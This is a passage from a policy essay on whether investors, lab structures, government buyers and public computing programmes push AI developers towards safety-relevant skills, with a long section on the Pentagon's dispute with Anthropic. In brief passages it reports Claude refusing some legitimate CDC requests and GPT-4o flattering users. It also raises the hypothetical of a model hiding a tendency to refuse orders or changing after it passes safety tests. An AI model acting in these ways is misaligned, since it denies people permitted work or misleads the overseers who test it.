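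These steps are therefore rather weak evidence on whether one developer can favour safety-relevant skills. Delaying pretraining holds up coding and forecasting alike, and they should then improve in much the same order as before. The 14-day wait restricts one dangerous use of a new model but doesn't change what the model has learned. Moving staff comes closest to changing the mix of skills, and some of those staff may develop models that can find errors in other models' work. But Anthropic assigned them to make its systems safer and more secure, not to make Claude better at forecasting, negotiation or policy advice.

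Even Amodei doesn't think companies acting alone are enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he presented the 14-day wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself. He wants such a limit in law, but calls pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable."

### Can a company's structure resist investors?

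Directors of an ordinary company might worry that shareholders would sue them for giving up profit. Anthropic's directors have less reason to worry, because it is a public benefit corporation and they have a duty to consider more than profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not members of the public who think Anthropic neglects safety. At a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's status therefore allows its directors to favour a skill that earns little, but puts little pressure on them to do so.

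Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. Williams and Freund explain that, under the 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the trust must both approve the company's risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk other companies already create.

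The trust's independence has limits. Under the 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees can replace directors, but they don't decide which tasks Claude practises, and they depend on the company for much of what they know about it. They could probably protect a chief executive who wanted to devote 5% of computing power to unprofitable skills, but they would find it much harder to make a reluctant one do so.

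Founders can also resist investors if they keep enough votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Those votes let a founder build what they want, which may or may not be safer, and a founder who owns a lot of shares also loses money when the price falls. At Anthropic, the founders' votes would help safety-relevant skills only as long as the founders put those skills ahead of sales.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the operating company and can remove them. After a restructuring in October 2025, it also owned about 26% of the company. On paper the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, but such power had already proved hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

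Investors had no formal power to overrule that board. The board gave way because staff could leave, and many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. OpenAI's switch to "time-discounted revenue" as its main measure showed that the foundation's control hasn't kept the company from putting revenue first, either.

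## Do labs with few or no products escape commercial demand?

Shareholders and staff can push a commercial developer to put sales first. Some AI labs sell little or nothing and are funded by investors, grants or a parent company instead. Such labs produced some of the best-known results in modern AI. DeepMind and OpenAI both began this way and later turned to products, but only OpenAI did so because it needed the money.

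### DeepMind and its rich parent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence." Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and then paid for years of research that earned very little. In 2018 DeepMind lost about £470 million on revenue of about £103 million, which came from other companies in the same group. The following year its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. DeepMind reported a small profit for 2020, but that profit is weak evidence of demand, because a parent can decide what it pays its own subsidiary.

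DeepMind used this freedom mainly for games and natural science. Its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Customers hadn't asked for either, but the results of both were easy to check. Every game of Go has a winner, and a regular scientific contest compares predicted protein shapes with measured ones that the entrants haven't seen. Even a lab without customers has reason to prefer work that it can score. DeepMind also had researchers working on AI safety, but it never made policy advice or negotiation a goal on the scale of Go or proteins.

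Google got some practical use out of DeepMind, including a more natural voice for its assistant and a way to cool data centres with less energy. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without success.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business. Five months later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined lab released the first Gemini models that December. Google could easily have kept paying for research without products, but it changed DeepMind's priorities because a competitor was threatening the business that funded the research. A lab with a rich parent company can do without its own customers, but it still depends on the parent's revenue. DeepMind has continued to work on biology since the merger, so product development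 has not replaced its scientific research.

### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion. It wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Donors eventually gave it only about $130 million. In its first years it built software for reinforcement learning research, a robot hand, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2, and the first GPT models.

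Some of OpenAI's early work was about safety. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to teach models goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed that a model could learn a goal from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The next year an OpenAI team proposed having two models debate each other to help a human judge find errors that the judge would struggle to spot alone.

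OpenAI later used learning from human choices to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. The method was useful for safety and also very valuable commercially. It also let developers train models on users' approval, which can make models flatter users, as later happened with GPT-4o.

By then OpenAI needed far more computing power than its donors could fund. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its budget, while DeepMind's total costs that year were about $442 million. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. At constant prices, a $7.9 million bill growing at that rate would reach about $90 million after one year and $1 billion after two. Prices were falling and the trend later slowed, but donations of $130 million couldn't have covered the bill for long.

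In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that capped investors' returns and left control with the nonprofit's board, a structure that Fortune (2024) calls complicated. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Unless OpenAI became successful enough to reach the cap, these investors had much the same reason to want profits as any others. OpenAI dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

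Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Eleven months later, about four and a half years after its founding as a nonprofit, OpenAI released its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3. Larger donations might have delayed that release, but OpenAI also wanted to offer its researchers a financial stake, as its competitors could. DeepMind's history suggests that OpenAI would eventually have released products even with ample money.

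### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product" and a business model that keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures." Two years later, it had a $32 billion valuation but no product or revenue, according to Dina (2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

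Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that the answer "will reveal itself." He said only "maybe" when Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. He explained that this might take too long, and that he had come to believe people need to see powerful AI in use because they find it hard to imagine.

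Patel also objected that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually. If Patel is right, a lab without customers escapes some commercial pressure but loses one of the best ways to find faults in its system.

SSI still has no customers to serve, but it may be under pressure to seek them. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One investor expected a first model within days, but there is no public sign that it appeared. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at only 8%.

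SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has used its freedom for safety. Sutskever told Patel that he would like to see AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life." That goal concerns a system's values, and a system with those values could still be poor at forecasting or negotiation. SSI also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

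The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that Sutskever has said SSI's research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions." Experts quoted by Globes guess that SSI has found a way for a model to keep learning after its training ends. Businesses would probably pay a lot for that, since an agent could learn a job by doing it. It could also make safety testing harder, because the model might change after passing the tests.

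### What patient investors are waiting for

Investors who accept no sales now usually expect larger sales later. Their patience is a form of postponed demand, and a rough calculation shows how much it can require. Suppose SSI's investors want an average return of 20% a year and are willing to wait ten years. The company must then be worth, on average,

$32 billion × 1.2¹⁰ = $198 billion

If SSI has a one-in-five chance of success and is otherwise worthless, success must be worth about $990 billion. A company valued at 20 times its annual profit would need to earn almost $50 billion a year to be worth that much. Each further year of waiting raises the required value by 20%. These assumptions are invented, but investors who want a normal return must care whether SSI's research ever makes money.

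A lab still has more choice about what to build when commercial demand is postponed than when it is immediate. A customer who pays for Codex wants better code this month. An investor with a ten-year horizon doesn't know which skills will sell by then, so a lab can try an unusual idea if it can explain why the idea might matter. Nvidia's investment in SSI is an example, since Nvidia saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before agreeing to the partnership, according to NVIDIA (2026).

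Nvidia also depends less than other investors on SSI selling a model, because it makes money when SSI buys chips. Globes puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and expects chip purchases to repay it. If SSI spent $4 billion of that on Nvidia systems, and Nvidia kept 70 cents of each dollar after production costs, Nvidia would get $2.8 billion back even if SSI never earned anything. The deal also won Nvidia a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to want SSI to use a lot of computing power, but not to want it to develop any particular capability.

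### Newer labs reach customers sooner

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing anything. That October it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt AI models to their own work. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater uses Tinker to improve performance on financial tasks.

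Reflection AI took a similar route. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024 and began with coding. Its first product, Asimov, answers engineers' questions about their company's software. In October 2025 Reflection raised $2 billion, in a round led by Nvidia, to build open-weight frontier models. It planned to earn money from large companies and governments that build on those models.

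| Lab | Main funding at first | First product for outside customers | Time from founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donations | Access to GPT-3, June 2020 | 4½ years |
| Reflection AI | Investors | Asimov, July 2025 | 16 months |
| Thinking Machines | Investors | Tinker, October 2025 | 8 months |
| SSI | Investors | None known | 2½ years so far |

The newer companies could find customers more easily than OpenAI did, because businesses already knew how to use language models. This makes a long period without products harder to defend to investors, who can see how quickly Anthropic's sales have grown.

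Thinking Machines still has some freedom. In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, with open weights, and Ghaffary reports that the company doesn't aim to make money from the model. Murati is also working on "interaction models," which should let people work with AI more naturally, for example by interrupting it. These are closer to the tools for human workers that Acemoglu wants than to full automation. But the company trained Inkling "for strong performance across the board," which suggests no special emphasis on safety-relevant skills. A smaller model released in November stood out on tests of software engineering and tool use, which are much the same skills that the commercial leaders sell.

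Training data may be part of the reason. Some new labs buy practice tasks from the companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic, so, like Chinese developers, they may acquire the same strengths. Inkling's training also included synthetic data generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot apparently bought training environments from Surge, so commercial developers' preferences may have shaped Inkling through Kimi.

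Other research-first companies have chosen goals far from office work. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to look for new materials, such as better superconductors, by combining AI with automated laboratories. Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million is for AI that improves itself, the ability MacAskill would most like to delay. Patient investors can therefore fund useful science or a dangerous capability, and their patience gives them no particular reason to fund forecasting or help with agreements.

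### Can they afford enough computing power?

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of Sutskever's interview. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was thought to be spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large developers use much of their computing power to serve customers, need engineers and salespeople, and divide their research among many products. He also argued that testing a new idea takes less computing power than exploiting it. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment.

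The gap has since grown in absolute terms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $13 billion a year on research and other computing. If SSI spent all of Nvidia's $5 billion on computing in a single year, it would spend less than 40% as much. SSI could still match Anthropic on one line of research if Anthropic gave that line less than 40% of that budget, which seems likely for almost any unusual idea.

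SSI may be further behind in staff than in computing, since Globes reports that it has just over 50 employees. By Tadepalli's formula, a lab with 38% of a competitor's research computing and equally many researchers would progress about 65% as fast. If it also had only a twentieth as many researchers, it would progress about an eighth as fast. The formula treats all researchers and ideas as equally good, but SSI's investors are betting that Sutskever's are better.

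Small labs, even those that sell nothing, also compete for researchers with larger companies that can pay them out of sales. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025. Стаценко reported in November 2026, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, that a third of Thinking Machines' team had left, some of them for Meta.

Nvidia has agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least one gigawatt of systems, starting in early 2027, compared with the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic had in 2025. In September, Thinking Machines was discussing a funding round of $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). That is about a sixth of the $35 billion that investors sought for a similar Anthropic project, so Thinking Machines will probably need to rent capacity, with steady income or repeated investment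 to pay for it.

The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the proposed valuation at $40 billion or more. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* gives a median forecast of $360 million in annualised revenue at the end of 2027. That is less than 1% of the proposed valuation, so investors would still be paying mostly for products that don't exist yet.

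### A nonprofit with a narrower aim

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Its purpose is much closer to the safety-relevant skills on MacAskill's and Forethought's lists. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true instead of giving a confident answer. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by another company's agent would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

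LawZero is funded by donors, who hold no shares, so it has no investors who will eventually want a return. But its starting budget was small compared with what Anthropic spends on safety research. That research used about $30 million of computing power every two weeks, an estimate based on its share of Anthropic's computing in one week of July 2026.

A small budget would matter less if LawZero only had to demonstrate a method, and it can save money by starting from open-weight models. But Bengio thinks an AI that checks an agent must be at least as smart as that agent, so LawZero would need a model near the frontier to protect people from the most capable agents. Computing costs of that kind drove OpenAI to turn from donors to investors.

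## What do defence and other government buyers ask for?

Governments can spend far more than LawZero's donors, and they already buy AI for their armed forces and offices. They are also supposed to look after the public, so they might pay for protective skills that private customers neglect. A government can influence a product in several ways:

- Specifications describe the work a product must do, such as translating intercepted messages.
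- Contract terms limit what each side may do, including what the buyer may use a model for.
- Security requirements determine where the model runs, who can see the data and which staff need clearance.
- Test access lets the buyer examine a model before accepting it.
- Exclusion means refusing to buy from a company, or forbidding other suppliers to use its products.

### The contracts of July 2025

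In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. It called this a "commercial-first approach". Private customers were already paying for agents, so the awards added to existing demand.

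*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts ran for two years. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over that period, each company would receive $25 million a quarter. The table compares that with what three of them earned. Bloomberg reported the xAI figure.

| Company and period | Average quarterly revenue | Contract's share |
|---|---|---|
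| xAI, third quarter of 2025 | $107 million | 23% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $580 million | 4.3% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 0.15% |

The money could matter a lot to xAI and somewhat to Anthropic when they signed. A year later, the whole $200 million equalled about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue. For a company of that size, the money matters less than what comes with a defence contract, such as security clearance, sales to other defence contractors and good relations with the government.

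### Models made for government

Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, is the clearest public case of government customers changing how a frontier developer trains its models. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. When Anthropic announced the models, it said they refused less often when handling classified material and were better at understanding intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data.

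Commercial models can be a poor fit for government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

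Claude Gov also has weaker monitoring than the commercial version. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers ran their own tests on each new Claude model, using realistic prompts, before approving it.

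Military planning is closer to the strategic foresight on MacAskill's list. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project in which AI agents help draft military plans and test them in simulated conflicts. A model that learns to anticipate an opponent's response might also help prevent a war, but Thunderforge's plans are secret and meant to help one side.

Government users can also wait a long time for capabilities that their suppliers already sell. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. More than a year after the Pentagon had awarded contracts for agents, the official still couldn't build them on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform.

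### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

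Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

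Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

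Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic's lawyer said that if the government didn't trust the model, it could stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

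**The government's case.** Hegseth said that the military must be able to use the models for every lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour or make it stop working during a war. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The America First Policy Institute argued in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

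The government's worry is more convincing for future models than for the ones it already has. Anthropic can't access a model once it is running on military systems, and the model doesn't change by itself. But the Pentagon will want newer versions, Anthropic decides how to train them, and tests might miss a hidden tendency to refuse certain orders. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. The risk of a hidden tendency is a good reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly and to choose a supplier with fewer restrictions, but a weak reason to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

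### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the 2010 law behind one designation covers sabotage by an adversary, not a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

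In the other case, which concerned a broader law from 2018, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and held that the Pentagon can't be expected to keep using old ones. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

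Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not restrictions that a supplier enforces openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude while it is pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

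### What the refusal achieved and cost

Competitors quickly took Anthropic's place. xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses of its models. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems. It accepted all lawful purposes too, but said its contract and technical safeguards would still prevent mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance, and Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

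By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Claude, Michael told reporters. He said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had caused no operational problems (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to say the change went well. Still, the Pentagon found other suppliers within months, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit what the military can do with AI. Michael also concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so any single developer will have less influence in future.

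Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the maximum annual revenue from the July 2025 contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to another model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. A government can therefore put much more pressure on a developer by scaring off its other customers than by withholding its own money.

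Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, which shows that a developer with enough private customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business. It doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because Lin stopped the broadest measures after a month.

Agencies also remained interested in what Anthropic's models could do. In April the company offered government partners access to Mythos, a model it was deploying to find and fix security flaws. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Political hostility apparently doesn't always stop agencies from using a model with an unusual and urgently needed skill.

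### Civilian buyers

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new rules for buying AI. Agencies must favour American products, avoid depending on one supplier, and prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. Companion rules require agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, such as who receives benefits, and to provide suitable human oversight.

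An executive order that July went further and described how the models themselves should behave. Its stated purpose was to keep "woke AI" out of government, and it requires language models to be politically neutral and truthful, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ability to report uncertainty is relevant to safety, whatever the order's political aims.

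In practice, the order requires documentation more than better models. Under guidance from December 2025, suppliers mainly have to provide descriptions of the model, rules for its use and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance sets no minimum standard for how well a model expresses uncertainty, though one would be fairly easy to write. For example, an agency could collect 1,000 answers that a model gave with 80% confidence and require that 75% to 85% of them be correct. A sample of that size would usually measure the true rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

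The government's bargaining power is also limited because it pays little. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI 42 cents for 18 months. At $20 a month for each of about two million civilian employees, one supplier would collect $480 million a year. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would come to rely on their products and pay more later. Agencies can still threaten to leave, but these fees don't pay for any special training.

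The dispute with Anthropic also affected these agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which had arranged the cheap deals, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury and several other departments began cutting off access within days. In March 2026 the GSA proposed that civilian AI contracts give the government the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose.

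Since 2019, a Canadian federal directive has required agencies to assess the likely effects of an automated decision system and place it in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. When an agency uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to examine and test it. This gives suppliers a reason to build systems that outsiders can check, but the directive covers only administrative decisions and does not require capabilities such as forecasting or negotiation.

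### Have governments bought safety-relevant skills?

Few of these requests require a developer to train a protective skill.

| What the buyer asks for | What the developer probably has to change |
|---|---|
| Agents for military and office work | Training, but much as for private customers |
| Work with intelligence documents and cybersecurity data | Training |
| Fewer refusals of legitimate government requests | Training, and sometimes monitoring |
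| Operation on classified networks | Hosting, staff clearances and security |
| Permission for all lawful uses | The contract, and training if the model refuses such uses |
| Truthful answers that admit uncertainty | Mostly documents, unless agencies start testing for it |
| Testing before use | Access for testers, and training if the model fails |

Finding security flaws is the best candidate for a protective skill that government wanted, but private customers want it too, and Anthropic gave national security customers some of its help with Mythos for free. None of the public contracts and rules sets a required score for forecasting, calibrated uncertainty or finding errors in another model's work. Classified specifications might set one, but they are more likely to serve a military mission than to help the wider public manage AI risk.

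Governments have done better at getting models tested. A developer that expects the Pentagon to examine each new model has a reason to make it reliable at the Pentagon's tasks. But government buyers, like private ones, have little reason to pay extra to prevent harm to other people. If a model makes mass surveillance cheaper, for example, the agency using it gets the information and citizens lose privacy.

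## Can public science programmes and subsidised computing change priorities?

Governments can pay for the computers, data and research that go into new AI products, and several now do so on a large scale.

### The main programmes

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and wants to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. The programme selected 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

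The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) helps American researchers who can't afford enough computing power. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024 (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The National Science Foundation is now making the programme permanent and will spend up to $35 million over five years on an operations centre. That money pays for coordination but not for research or computers (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). A separate $100 million will initially support ten regional computing hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

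Britain's main public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and start-ups can apply for time on it, and the government's AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing. The government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

The European Union wants up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for companies, universities and public authorities. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The plan assumes €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. So far the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and it is still accepting bids.

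Switzerland has gone further and trained a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its training data and methods, and anyone can use it.

Anthropic's $13 billion a year for research and other computing is a commercial benchmark for the size of these programmes. It would rent about 500,000 good Nvidia chips from 2022 around the clock, at $3 an hour per chip.

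| Programme | Size | Compared with a year of Anthropic's research computing |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | 38% |
| NAIRR-related regional hubs | $100 million | 0.8% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | 1.1% |
| Training Apertus | about 4.4 million chip-hours | 0.1% |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 chips | 44% |
| EU gigafactories, complete | 600,000 chips | 120% |

The Genesis percentage is too high, because some of the $5 billion pays for research teams and the total may cover several years. The first-phase figure for Europe comes from planning slides on the Polish government's website. Even when complete, the gigafactories would need less than one gigawatt of power if they used chips like these, while Anthropic plans to have more than 15 gigawatts in 2028.

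### How public money could reach a model's training

Training a public model gives a government the most direct control over what the model can do. About 40% of the text used to train Apertus wasn't in English, and the model covers Swiss German and Romansh, which frontier developers have little commercial reason to teach. But Apertus is small by frontier standards, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

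A government could get a stronger public model by starting with another developer's open-weight model and paying only for post-training. It could then choose to train the model on tasks in forecasting or policy advice.

Giving researchers computing time has a less direct effect. Researchers can study questions that companies neglect, and if they publish a good test, developers may start trying to improve their models' results on it. Some useful experiments are fairly cheap. Training on as many tasks as Mercor used to improve Alibaba's model would cost about $4.6 million in computing, so $100 million could pay for around 20 such experiments. But researchers mostly propose their own topics, and a programme that funds any good AI research may produce very little work on safety-relevant skills.

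Governments can also attract companies with data and well-defined problems. AlphaFold is the best example. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that scientists had been filling since the 1970s, and entered it in a contest that had run since 1994. Publicly funded researchers supplied both the data and a trusted way to score the results, but they didn't pay DeepMind to enter.

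A similar archive for safety-relevant skills might contain old forecasts with their outcomes, or faulty AI answers with the errors marked by experts. It would make these skills cheaper to train, but developers would still need a reason to use it. AlphaFold was a specialised model, so its history doesn't show that public data would change the priorities of a company training a general-purpose model.

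The Genesis Mission tries to attract companies in much the same way. The executive order that created it required the Department of Energy to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and to use federal data to train scientific models. In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

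These pledges are weak evidence that Genesis has changed what developers train. The companies promised tools and credits, much of which they already sell, and credits cost them less than face value. If OpenAI spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, as Anthropic does, its $200 million pledge might cost around $30 million. In return, the companies get scientists as users, some of whom may later pay.

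Anthropic has been buying more training tasks in biology. This may be a response to public science programmes or to drug companies, which also want models that understand biology. If a developer bought tasks for a Genesis challenge with few private customers, such as nuclear fusion, that would be stronger evidence of the programmes' influence.

### Most programmes have other goals

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the projects' aims as breakthroughs in energy, discovery science and national security. The EU wants sovereignty and competitiveness. These goals allow for better forecasting or error-finding but don't require either.

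Europe's gigafactories will also depend heavily on private customers. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, quotes a Commission proposal for the EU to cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, with member states at least matching it. Governments would promise to buy computing time instead of building the centres themselves. If they bought about a third of it, the operators would have to sell the rest, presumably to whoever paid most.

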